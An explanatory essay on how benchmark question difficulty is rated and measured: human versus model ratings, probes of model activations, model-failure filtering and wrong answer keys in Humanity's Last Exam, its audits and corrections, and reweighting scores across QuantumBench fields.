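When models fail a question that annotators rated easy, the rating may be wrong, and people would fail the question too, or the rating may be right about people, and different things are hard for models. Kordi and colleagues favor the second explanation, but their data can't rule out the first. They compared the models' results with ratings, school grades, answer lengths and similar measures, none of which records whether people answered the questions correctly.

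Ratings often predict people's results poorly too, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.57 for the medical and GCSE questions. The correlations with models' results are similar. *RIDE* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, found a rank correlation of 0.34 between human difficulty ratings and difficulty estimated from 35 models' answers. Inaccurate ratings will predict models' results badly even if people and models find exactly the same questions hard.

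Measurements of human performance are more useful here than ratings. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) compared estimates of how difficult 1,676 tasks are for models with the time people took to complete them, and found a rank correlation of about 0.42. Part of the reason it isn't higher may be that a task can take a long time but still be simple.

*Easy2Hard-Bench* also has three collections, of mathematics contest problems, programming problems and chess puzzles, whose difficulty ratings come from people's results. The accuracy of six leading models of 2024 generally fell as the problems became harder for people, but there were exceptions. Claude 3 Opus, for example, did relatively well on some of the harder chess puzzles.

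Dutch word puzzles show a similar overlap. In *The Shared Word* (2026), three people answered each puzzle, and models were generally more accurate on puzzles that more of the people had solved. Aya Expanse 32B solved 18% of the puzzles that all three people got wrong and 47% of those that all three got right. Yet the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three got wrong. This may be because it is better at all the puzzles, not because different puzzles are hard for it. Some of the 43 may also be only moderately hard, since three people who each have an even chance of solving a puzzle will all get it wrong one time in eight.

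The clearest evidence that models and people find different things hard is a type of question on which models consistently do worse than people's results would suggest. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) compared models with human success rates on Japanese quiz questions and found that models had more trouble, relative to people, when the answer had no Wikipedia entry or was a number. Counting the mugs in a picture that give off no steam is a similar case, and the obvious cause is how models read images.

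Both explanations are therefore probably true of different questions. Ratings contain enough error to account for many of the mismatches, and models' weaknesses account for others. For QuantumBench, a small experiment could show which matters more. Physics students could answer 80 questions that the annotators rated easy, mixing 40 that most models got wrong with 40 that most got right. At ten minutes per question, this would take each student about 13 hours. If the students did much worse on the questions that most models got wrong, the labels would need correcting, or the questions might be flawed. If they did equally well on both sets, the labels would be right about people, and the questions that most models got wrong could help show what is hard for models but not for people.

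## Can a language model do the rating?

One person could rate all of QuantumBench on a single scale in about 15 hours, but larger projects would take too long. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 benchmark questions on 18 scales, a total of 289,944 labels. Their human annotators usually needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale, so one person would have needed roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours for the whole job.

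A model can also rate questions from every subfield, whereas QuantumBench's annotators skipped topics they didn't know. To check the model's labels, researchers compare them with either experts' ratings or test-takers' results, and the choice matters a great deal.

### GPT-5 as a QuantumBench annotator

Minami and colleagues had GPT-5-chat, a version of GPT-5 without extended reasoning, rate every question in QuantumBench. The prompts contained the same level definitions that the human annotators had used. The annotators had put most questions at difficulty 2 or 3, but the model spread its labels almost evenly over levels 2, 3 and 4. It also tended to rate the required expertise higher than the annotators did.

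Minami and colleagues offer two possible explanations, neither of which they tested. The first is that the model recognised that few questions were extremely easy or hard, but couldn't tell the middle levels apart and chose among them more or less at random. The second is a bias toward length. Other researchers have found that models grading answers tend to favour long ones, and many QuantumBench questions have detailed descriptions and a lot of equations.

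An even spread of labels is weak evidence of random choice, because a model whose labels are useful can produce the same spread. Suppose that people put 300 questions at level 2 and 300 at level 3. A model that ranks the questions in the same order, but puts 200 at each of levels 2, 3 and 4, will match people's labels on half of them. A model that picks one of the three levels at random will also spread its labels roughly evenly, but will match only about a third. Having GPT-5-chat rate the same questions several times would help to tell these cases apart, because random labels would keep changing.

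Random labels would also partly explain why the model's ratings are higher than the human ones, without a bias toward length. Labels spread evenly over levels 2 to 4 average 3, which is above the human average of 2.68. A bias toward length would be easy to test separately by adding irrelevant text to some questions and checking whether their ratings go up.

### Ratings that are too low for students

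*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' difficulty ratings with real test-takers' results. It used 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam (USMLE), 793 English reading questions from Cambridge, and more than 2,700 questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Each of 21 models was given the questions with their correct answers and estimated how difficult each question was.

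The models' estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the students' results. The correlation was higher for SAT mathematics (0.41) than for the medical questions (0.13). GPT-4.1 did best overall with 0.44, while the newer and more capable GPT-5 had 0.34. The models' difficulty estimates were bunched together and generally too low, so they overestimated the students.

These correlations are not obviously worse than those of human experts. The Groningen professors' correlations were lower, and those of the panels that compared GCSE questions ranged from about the same to twice as high, though on different exams. Averaging several models' estimates may help less than one would hope, because the models shared mistakes. Like the professors, they agreed more with one another than with the students' results.

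The estimates may be low partly because the questions are easy for the models themselves. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models. Li and colleagues told the models to act as weak students, but this typically changed their accuracy by less than a percentage point. GPT-4.1 even did slightly better on the medical questions as a weak student (90.6%) than without a role (89.5%).

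Role-playing was more useful for rating questions than for answering them. Averaging GPT-5's estimates across the different student roles raised its correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute this to random errors cancelling out, since no single role helped consistently. If they are right, averaging several estimates made without roles might work just as well.

The ratings also predicted the models' own mistakes poorly. When a question that a model got wrong was paired with one it got right, the model had rated the one it got wrong as harder only 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. This may be because the models were rating difficulty for students and could see the answers. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions and then rate their own effort, ability and confidence. The effort and ability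 ratings usually predicted failures at least as well as the confidence ratings did.

### Too high and too low at once

GPT-5-chat rated QuantumBench questions as harder than human experts did, while the models in Li and colleagues' study rated exam questions as easier than they proved to be. These results are compatible because the first compares model ratings with expert opinion and the second compares them with student performance. Experts often underestimate difficulty too, as the physics graduate students did with questions on electricity and magnetism.

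Suppose experts expect 80% of students to answer a question correctly, a model estimates 65%, and the true figure is 45%. A study that treated the experts' ratings as correct would conclude that the model overrated the question's difficulty, even though the model actually underrated it and came closer to the true figure than the experts did.

This may not be the whole explanation, because the studies also used different subjects, models and scales. Without students' answers to the QuantumBench questions, the disagreement doesn't show whether the annotators or GPT-5-chat gave better labels.

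### Rating or comparing medical questions

*What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) tested newer models on the same USMLE collection and on PANCE, the licensing exam for American physician assistants. Twelve models rated each question's difficulty from 0 (easiest) to 100 (hardest), both with and without a rubric describing what makes questions easier or harder.

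Claude Opus 5 wrote the rubric for each exam after seeing several hundred other questions and their real difficulty. It attributed difficulty to misleading clues, several plausible options, and facts that the test-taker can't work out. In one PANCE question, for example, the test-taker must identify which of a patient's conditions rules out a copper contraceptive coil. The answer is Wilson disease, in which copper builds up in the body. A student who has never learned this can't easily infer it from the case, and the patient's other conditions look like more familiar warning signs. The rubrics gave little weight to question length.

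The models were told in the prompt that the questions were spread evenly over the scale, so the average rating should have been around 50. GPT-5.6 Sol's average was 19 on USMLE and 12 on PANCE, and it never rated a question above 68. Llama 3.3 70B came closer, with an average of 55 on USMLE, but it was much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at putting the questions in order.

The table shows some of the results on the 201 USMLE test questions. Weighted kappa here measures whether a model put each question in the right fifth of the scale.

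| Model | Rank correlation, no rubric | Rank correlation, rubric | Weighted kappa, no rubric | Weighted kappa, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

With the rubric, models tended to use more of the scale, which often moved questions into the right fifth but didn't generally improve their ranking. All five commercial models had lower rank correlations on both exams when they used the rubric, although Claude Opus 5's barely changed. Benchmark makers may do better without a rubric like this one if they only want to rank questions, but it is more useful for estimating how many questions are hard.

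Comparing questions in pairs is much more practical for a model than for a person, because a model can work through thousands of pairs. Xiong and colleagues had the seven open-weight models choose the harder question in each of 1,200 pairs per exam. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order.

Without a rubric, the best model, Gemma 4 31B, was right about 63% of the time on both exams, and the worst result was 52%. Guessing would give 50%. Many choices depended on which question came first. In the most consistent result, Gemma 4's on PANCE, swapping the order changed the choice on 15% of the pairs. Nemotron 3 Nano's choice changed on 37%. Adding the rubric lowered consistency in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and exam. Anyone using this method should therefore present each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of comparisons.

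A rank correlation can be used to estimate the share of pairs a model would put in the right order. If ratings and true difficulty follow bell curves, Gemma 4's correlation of 0.32 on USMLE corresponds to about 61%, slightly below the 63.5% it achieved by comparing pairs. On PANCE, its correlation of 0.40 corresponds to about 64%, slightly above the 63.2% from comparisons. By this estimate, comparing pairs was better for all seven models on USMLE and worse for six of the seven on PANCE. The estimate is rough, especially because Xiong and colleagues chose the pairs to cover both small and large differences in difficulty. But it gives little reason to think comparisons are generally better than single ratings. The comparisons did not include the commercial models, which included the best at single ratings.

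### Reading difficulty inside the model

A model may contain more information about difficulty than its written ratings reveal. As it processes a question, it produces thousands of internal numbers called activations. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, used these to predict difficulty with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum:

predicted difficulty = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

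The *h* values are activations from one layer of the model at one position in the text. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that its output matches the known difficulty of a set of questions as closely as possible. Lugoloobi and Russell split 500 questions from each collection into fifths, fitted the probe to four of them and tested it on the other, repeating this until they had tested it on every fifth.

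The best probes had a rank correlation with difficulty estimated from people's results of 0.88 for competition mathematics and 0.81 for programming contests. Both are far higher than the correlations for ratings that models write down.

The comparison is unfair to written ratings, though, because the probe had hundreds of questions with known difficulty to learn from, while the models in Li and colleagues' study had none. Contest problems may also vary more in difficulty than the questions in a single exam, which would make a high correlation easier to achieve. Lugoloobi and Russell report the best result from the many layers and positions they tested, so their figures are probably a little too high.

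For arithmetic word problems, where difficulty was measured from models' results instead of people's, the best correlation was only 0.58. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent how hard a problem is for people better than how hard it is for models. That may be true, but the problems also differed. A fairer test would use both measures of difficulty on the same problems.

Using a probe on a new science benchmark would require an open-weight model and a few hundred similar questions that people had already answered. QuantumBench has no human answers. If its makers collected them for some of the questions, a probe might estimate the difficulty of the rest.

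### Eighteen scales instead of one

In Zhou and colleagues' method, ADeLe, GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on 18 separate scales instead of giving it a single difficulty rating. Each scale has example questions for every level. Eleven scales are for abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding text, and five are for areas of knowledge, including the natural sciences. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how much time it takes.

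ADeLe separately rates things that QuantumBench's difficulty scale combines. An exercise with ten simple additions that must all be right is more difficult than a single addition, but the reasoning is no more advanced. ADeLe would give it a higher rating for time and the same rating for quantitative reasoning. ADeLe's knowledge levels run roughly from elementary school to graduate education, so they are closer to QuantumBench's expertise scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 should be able to solve a level 3 question and one in 10,000 a level 5 question.

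To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 questions on each scale, with three people per question. They discussed large disagreements and settled on a consensus. The average agreement was 0.83 among the people before the discussion and 0.86 between their consensus and GPT-4o. The measure they used, *r*_WG, is usually defined as

*r*_WG = 1 − *s*²/σ²

where *s*² is the variance of the ratings for a question and σ² is the variance expected if raters chose every level equally often. With six levels, σ² is about 2.92. Two ratings that are one level apart have a variance of 0.5, which gives 1 − 0.5/2.92 ≈ 0.83. Two annotators who disagreed by one level on every question would therefore score 0.83. Unlike kappa, the measure also makes no allowance for how often annotators actually use each level. The result does show that GPT-4o was usually close to the consensus, but not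 that it usually chose the same level.

In the version of the paper published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe some larger disagreements, and GPT-4o gave the higher rating in all of them. For a question about the results of fertilisation, human raters gave a 0 for knowledge of applied sciences and GPT-4o gave a 4. The human raters may have seen it as purely a natural science question, in which case the disagreement was about its subject rather than its difficulty.

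They also tested whether the ratings could predict which questions 15 models would answer correctly. One predictor used the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, this predictor gave the right one a higher chance of success 84% of the time. A second predictor, which used only GPT-4o's rating of the question's difficulty from 1 to 5, did so 73% of the time. On tasks that they had not used to build the predictors, the figure was 81% for the first predictor and about 70% for the second. On benchmarks that they had not used, it was 75% and about 70%.

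The separate scales therefore contain useful information that a single rating misses, at least about models. But some of the advantage has little to do with reasoning or knowledge, because one of the two most useful inputs for each of the three model families was how hard the answer was to guess. For multiple-choice questions, that depends largely on the number of options.

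## What happens when questions are kept because models fail them?

Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierScience tested draft questions on leading models and kept only those that the models failed, before anyone rated the questions. Such a model filter ensures that a new benchmark is hard for the models available at the time. It also makes wrong answer keys more common and puts the models used in the filter at a disadvantage when they are later tested on the benchmark.

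### Six models at the door

Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam had to try each question on several models before submitting it. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the benchmark's paper published in *Nature*, lists six models for text-only questions: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, o1-mini and o1-preview. The last two can't read images, so contributors tried questions with images on only the other four.

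A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, because that model might have been lucky. The allowance makes a big difference. If six models guess blindly among five options, the chance that at most one of them hits the key is

0.8⁶ + 6 × 0.2 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.66

so about two thirds of such questions pass. If all six models had to fail, only 26% would.

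The paper also describes the multiple-choice rule as requiring the models to do worse on average than random guessing, which would score 20% on a question with five options. For five-option text questions, the two rules are equivalent, because one correct answer out of six is 17% and two are 33%. They differ for five-option image questions, where one correct answer out of four is 25%, so the question would pass the first rule and fail the second.

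Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that the models would fail, which produced about 13,000 questions. Human review reduced these to 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers drew the 2,500 public questions and a private set. Many of the attempts were probably revisions of earlier questions. When a model gave the right answer for a bad reason, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for instance by adding more answer options.

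A model that fails a question once may get it right later, because its answers vary between attempts. On the finished benchmark, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%, although all four had been used to filter the questions. The organisers therefore warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

### Why wrong keys get through

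When a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, so the filter keeps the question even if it is easy.

Suppose that 5% of submissions have a wrong key and that no model ever gives the answer in that key. All of these questions pass. If the models solve 60% of the sound questions, the other 40% pass too, which is 0.95 × 0.4 = 38% of all submissions. Among the questions that pass, the share with a wrong key is then 0.05/(0.05 + 0.38), or about 12%. In general, if *w* is the share of wrong keys among submissions and *s* the share of sound questions that the models solve, the share of wrong keys after filtering is

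*w*′ = *w*/(*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*))

| Sound questions that the models solve | Wrong keys among the questions that pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 60% | 12% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 51% |

As models improve, fewer sound questions pass this filter, while all the faulty ones still do. Anyone who builds a benchmark this way with 2026 models will therefore need to check the answer keys more carefully than the organisers did in 2024, unless contributors write much harder questions.

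The organisers' figures allow a rough estimate of how much the filter raises the share of wrong answer keys. If the 70,000 attempts had all been different questions, the 13,000 that passed would be 19% of them. If the filter also passed every question with a wrong key, the share of wrong keys would have grown by a factor of 70,000/13,000, or about 5.4. An error rate of 3% in the submitted keys would then have become 16% in the questions sent to reviewers.

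Because of revisions, there were fewer than 70,000 different questions, which lowers the estimated factor. But each revision can also introduce a mistake, and a question with a wrong answer key is more likely to pass the filter. The exception is when a model makes the same mistake as the author and so matches the wrong key, which makes the filter more likely to remove the question.

An exact-answer question gets into Humanity's Last Exam only if none of the models' answers matches its answer key. Before human review, the question's writer may therefore be the only one who has reached that answer. Reviewers could have caught many of the wrong keys, but Phan and colleagues did not require them to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. GPQA Diamond's selection rule instead helps screen out wrong keys, because two experts had to reach each answer independently.

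### What the audits found

In July 2025, researchers at FutureHouse, which develops AI tools for searching the scientific literature, examined the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They used a literature-search agent called Crow and independent experts. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives the first figure as 29%.

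A conflict with the literature doesn't prove that an answer key is wrong, because papers contain mistakes and a search agent can misread them. But the 29% excludes answers that depend on interpretation. Some of those questions may have two defensible answers, only one of which is in the key.

In their own audits, the organisers sampled questions from the whole benchmark and had students solve them in full. Each of the two rounds used 200 questions according to the *Nature* paper, or 300 according to the earlier preprint. The first round was meant to find the kinds of questions that tended to be imprecise, such as those that relied on rounded numbers or came from question writers with low acceptance rates. The organisers removed or revised similar questions and then audited a new sample. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers, which would be 385 of the 2,500 questions.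 If the estimate comes from a sample of 200, chance could easily make it five percentage points too high or too low.

The organisers arranged a separate review by several experts for biology, chemistry and health, the subjects closest to those in FutureHouse's audit. The disagreement rate was about 18%, or 25% when they counted every question to which at least one reviewer objected.

Physics has a similar problem. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason about physics, used 99 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam that had exact answers and required several steps of reasoning. On close review, 16 had answer keys that were wrong or made no physical sense. The study later dropped 11 more questions, some because they were ill-posed or contradicted themselves. Three described imaginary universes whose rules were too vague to give a unique answer.

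### The organisers' reply

The organisers argue that one expert's objection is not enough to call a question wrong. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or basic concept that confirmed the answer, and the others had missed it. If a single objection is enough, adding reviewers also produces more false alarms. Three reviewers who each independently object to 5% of sound questions will together flag 14% of them.

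This is a good reason to let reviewers discuss their objections, and it explains much of the difference between 18% and 29%. But the discussions included the author, who usually knew the subject best and had an interest in keeping the question, so a reviewer with a valid objection may have given in. Several reviewers can also miss the same mistake, so even the 25% isn't an upper limit.

The organisers also say that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily check against the literature. They wanted such questions because the answers are not on the web. Unpublished experiments are a good explanation for answers with no support in the literature, but a weaker one for the 29% that papers contradicted. Even if a contributor's experiment is right and the papers are wrong, nobody outside the laboratory can confirm it, and a model that relies on the best published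 evidence is marked wrong.

They also say that some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible of the listed options. A reviewer looking for independent proof of the answer might so reject a fair question. This may explain some of the objections, but only 24% of the public questions are multiple choice. The physics study used no multiple-choice questions and still found that 16% of the answer keys were wrong.

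The organisers compare their 15.4% disagreement rate with similar rates in other well-known machine learning benchmarks, but the same rate can do more harm in a difficult benchmark. If two models would score 20% and 25% with a perfect answer key, making 15% of the answers in the key wrong would lower their scores to about 17% and 21%. Errors that affect some subjects more than others can also distort the ranking of models.

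### Repairing the exam

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba and its Qwen language-model team, is the most extensive correction so far and covers all 2,500 public questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the author's solution, while several models attempted it up to eight times. In-house experts then reviewed the judgments and the models' attempts, and accepted 668 questions without changes.

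Two independent teams of experts proposed corrections to questions that seemed repairable, and the in-house experts decided on the final versions. The project revised 1,143 questions this way. The remaining 689 are in an "uncertain" group, which includes questions that nobody on the project had the expertise to settle. The project attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so a history question could end up in this group even if nothing was wrong with it.

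The 1,143 revisions don't mean that 46% of the keys were wrong. Some changed only the author's solution, which has no effect on a model's score, and others fixed notation in the question. Two examples show how different the corrections to answers could be:

- In a medical question, a patient had complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements. The original key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brainstem. The corrected key is the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus.
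- A computer science question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it piece by piece. It asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original key was "less than 1", because a graphics processor carries out the two calculations slightly differently. The corrected key is exactly 1, because the two probabilities are identical in theory.

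The second correction is debatable. An engineer who has run such a system may well have seen a rate just below 1, which is the kind of hands-on knowledge the organisers wanted to test. The question needed to specify whether it was about the algorithm or the hardware.

Zhai and colleagues tested models on the original and corrected versions of the text-only questions. The last two columns below cover only questions in which the problem or the answer had changed:

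| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% | 29% | 8% | 43% |

The errors had lowered all five models' overall scores by 8 to 12 points without changing their ranking.

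These scores also show roughly what share of questions had a revision that affected scoring. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the revised questions and 9.95 points overall. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the revised ones make up 9.95/38.0 = 26% of all questions. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 also give 26%, and those for DeepSeek-V3.2 give 29%.

That share allows an estimate of how the models did on the questions that Zhai and colleagues did not revise. Grok 4.1 got about 24% of these right, compared with 43% of the revised questions after correction. For GPT-5.2, the figures are about 40% and 52%. Gemini 3 Pro did only about one percentage point better on the corrected questions, but none of the five models did worse on them.

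This pattern is to be expected from the filter. A sound question had to be difficult to be kept, but an easy question could also be kept if its answer key was wrong, because models' correct answers were marked as errors. Once the key is corrected, models can get those easy questions right.

How Zhai and colleagues repaired the questions may also explain some of the pattern. Models suggested corrections, so the new keys may be biased towards answers that models tend to give. Human experts made the final decisions, but an unsure expert could be swayed by several models that agree. Some of the unrevised questions are in the uncertain group and may still have wrong keys, which would lower scores on them.

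The errors had also made models look overconfident. Humanity's Last Exam asks models how confident they are in each answer, and concludes from the high confidence of many wrong answers that models often fail to recognise when a question is too hard for them. Calibration error measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the revised questions fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. The model had apparently been confident and right in many of these cases.

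Comparing models' answers may be an easy way to find wrong answer keys. If several strong models from different companies confidently give the same answer and it differs from the key, an expert should check the question again. Low confidence can also be a sign that a question is unclear or faulty. When Zhai and colleagues repaired such problem statements, the average confidence of each model they tested rose by 2 to 11 points.

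Other corrected versions are smaller. FutureHouse released a vetted set of chemistry and biology questions after its audit. HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes as "refined and updated", has 1,000 questions. Of these, 272 include an image, about twice the share in the original. The organisers have also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they plan to update regularly with corrections and new questions.

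### How much of the exam is left?

Scores on the original benchmark have risen quickly. GPT-5 scored 25.3% in the *Nature* paper, and Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* now lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 61.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 59.1%. But the leaderboard uses the 2,158 text-only questions from the May 2025 revision, while GPT-5's score includes questions with images.

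Wrong answer keys limit how much further these scores can rise. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer will score about 85%. The organisers call this kind of limit a noise ceiling. If Claude Opus 5.5 never matches a wrong key, its score of 61.4% would then mean that it gets 73% (61.4/84.6) of the correctly keyed questions right.

Wrong answer keys also account for a larger share of the questions that models miss as the models improve. Claude Opus 5.5 misses 38.6% of the questions, and wrong keys would explain 15.4 percentage points of that, or 40% of its misses. They would explain only 16% of the misses for GPT-4o, which missed 97.3% of the questions. Analysts who use failures on this benchmark to study current models' weaknesses should therefore check the keys first.

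On HLE-Diamond, Claude Opus 5.5 averages 68% across the reasoning and knowledge questions. The two scores don't show how much of the seven-point improvement came from corrected answer keys, because HLE-Diamond also has a different mix of questions and adds images.

### The models that built the test

Keeping only the questions that a model fails is unfair to that model. Suppose that models A and B each solve 500 of 1,000 submitted questions, with 400 solved by both. If the organisers keep only the 500 questions that A failed, B can solve 100 of them and scores 20%. A scores 0%, or a little more if its answers vary between attempts, even though the two models did equally well on the original questions.

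Using both models as the filter would remove this advantage, but a third model outside the filter would still have one. Humanity's Last Exam filtered with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which put those three companies' models at a disadvantage. DeepSeek R1, which was not in the filter, scored 8.5%, slightly more than o1's 8.0%. The difference is well within the margin of error, and R1 answered only the text questions, so this comparison can't show whether the filter lowered o1's score.

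FrontierScience tested its draft problems only on OpenAI's internal models. If a model solved an Olympiad problem, the writer had to change the problem. If a model scored highly on a research problem, the writer had to rework it substantially or OpenAI discarded it. Wang and colleagues expect this to bias the benchmark against those models. They don't name the models, but GPT-5.2 probably has more in common with them than Google's Gemini 3 Pro does. GPT-5.2's one-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro on the Olympiad part may therefore understate its advantage.

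The bias probably weakens as new models become less like the ones used to filter the problems, but it may not disappear. Models from the same company often share training data and methods, so they may fail on the same problems. OpenAI could measure the effect by testing its own and other companies' models on a random sample of the first drafts, including problems it later changed or discarded. If its models compared better with the others on the drafts than on the published problems, the difference would be an estimate of the bias.

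## Can scores be compared across subjects?

If a model scores 85% in quantum mechanics and 70% in optics, it may be worse at optics, or the optics questions may be harder. Minami and colleagues therefore warn against comparing one model's scores across different parts of QuantumBench, because difficulty and required expertise vary between its nine fields and between its three question types. They recommend comparing different models within a field instead. Two models that answer the same optics questions face the same mix of difficulty and expertise levels.

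### What is in each QuantumBench field

The fields also differ in size and in the kind of work that the questions involve:

| Field | Questions | Algebraic | Numerical | Conceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum mechanics | 212 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| Optics | 157 | 64% | 26% | 10% |
| Quantum field theory | 107 | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| Quantum chemistry | 86 | 19% | 74% | 7% |
| Quantum computation | 60 | 90% | 2% | 8% |
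| Photonics | 57 | 95% | 2% | 4% |
| Mathematics | 37 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| String theory | 33 | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| Nuclear physics | 18 | 6% | 83% | 11% |

The fields add up to 767 questions, two short of the stated total of 769.

Comparing a model's scores in nuclear physics and quantum field theory largely means comparing numerical calculation with algebra. A model that often makes arithmetic mistakes will look weak at nuclear physics even if it understands nuclei well. Subject also affects comparisons between question types. Of the 144 numerical questions, 105 are on quantum chemistry or optics, so a low numerical score may reflect poor knowledge of those two fields.

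No question is at the top level of either scale, so a perfect score would show that a model can do quantum coursework, but not that it can find a method when none is apparent or understand a question that only researchers understand.

Minami and colleagues claim only that QuantumBench tests the fundamental knowledge and reasoning that research requires. They point out that research tasks often aren't multiple choice, and that scientists have to set a goal, break the work into steps, check the results and interpret them. A low score is stronger evidence about research ability than a high one, because a model that often gets standard homework wrong is unlikely to be a reliable research assistant in that field.

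### Equal ability, unequal scores

Suppose a model answers 90% of level 2 questions and 60% of level 4 questions correctly in both field A and field B. In field A, 80% of the questions are at level 2 and the rest at level 4. In field B, only 20% are at level 2. The model's scores are

Field A: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%

Field B: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%

The model is equally good at both fields, and the 18-point gap comes entirely from their different shares of questions at each difficulty level.

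The remedy is to work out the accuracy at each level separately and then average the levels with the same weights in both fields. If *a*ᵢ is the accuracy at level *i* and *w*ᵢ the weight of that level, the adjusted score is

*S* = Σ *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ

With equal weights for the two levels, the model scores 75% in both fields. Demographers use this method to compare death rates between countries whose populations differ in age.

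The choice of weights doesn't matter here because the model has the same accuracy at each level in both fields. When it doesn't, the weights can decide which field comes out ahead:

| | Level 2 accuracy | Level 4 accuracy | Score with 80% at level 2 | Score with 20% at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field A | 95% | 50% | 86% | 59% |
| Field B | 85% | 70% | 82% | 73% |

A model might be more accurate in field A than in field B on easy questions, but less accurate on hard ones. Which field it does better in overall then depends on how much weight each difficulty level gets. No set of weights is the correct one, so it is better to report the accuracy at each level.

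The difficulty mixes of real benchmarks can be closer together than 80% and 20%. *SuperGPQA* (2025), a benchmark covering 285 graduate disciplines, has these shares:

| | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 25.0% | 43.9% | 31.1% |
| Science | 15.2% | 42.0% | 42.8% |

A model that answered 80% of the easy questions, 60% of the middle ones and 40% of the hard ones correctly in both engineering and science would score 58.8% in engineering and 54.5% in science, because the two subjects have different mixes of difficulty. With nearly 8,000 engineering questions and almost 10,000 science questions, chance would typically move either score by less than a point. A standard significance test would therefore correctly confirm that the 4.3-point gap is real, but it would not show whether the model is better at engineering.

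Reweighting also makes scores less precise. Suppose a field has 80 questions at level 2 and 20 at level 4, and a model gets 90% of the level 2 questions and 60% of the level 4 questions right. Its ordinary score has a margin of error of about seven points either way. Giving the levels equal weight raises the margin to about 11 points, because half of the adjusted score depends on only 20 questions.

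Fields also differ in the expertise their questions require and in their mix of question types. Adjusting for these as well as difficulty would mean sorting each field's questions into groups that match on all three. Even without the two empty top levels, there are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 possible groups, and nuclear physics has only 18 questions. Readers of the QuantumBench paper can't adjust even for difficulty alone, because it reports accuracy by field and by difficulty level, but not by difficulty level within each field.

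### Does a level mean the same thing in every field?

Reweighting assumes that a level 3 question in string theory is as hard as a level 3 question in optics. That is doubtful when different people rate different fields. QuantumBench's annotators could skip topics, so only one or two specialists may have rated some of the string theory questions, while all three annotators rated most of the quantum mechanics questions.

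Specialists may find questions in their own field easier than other people would. Suppose field B from the first example has 100 questions, 20 easy and 80 hard, and its only annotator labels 20 of the hard ones as level 2. Level 2 then contains 20 questions on which the model is 90% accurate and 20 on which it is 60% accurate, for an average of 75%. Accuracy at level 4 is still 60%, so with equal weights the adjusted score is 67.5% in field B, compared with 75% in field A. Reweighting only reduces the false gap from 18 points to 7.5.

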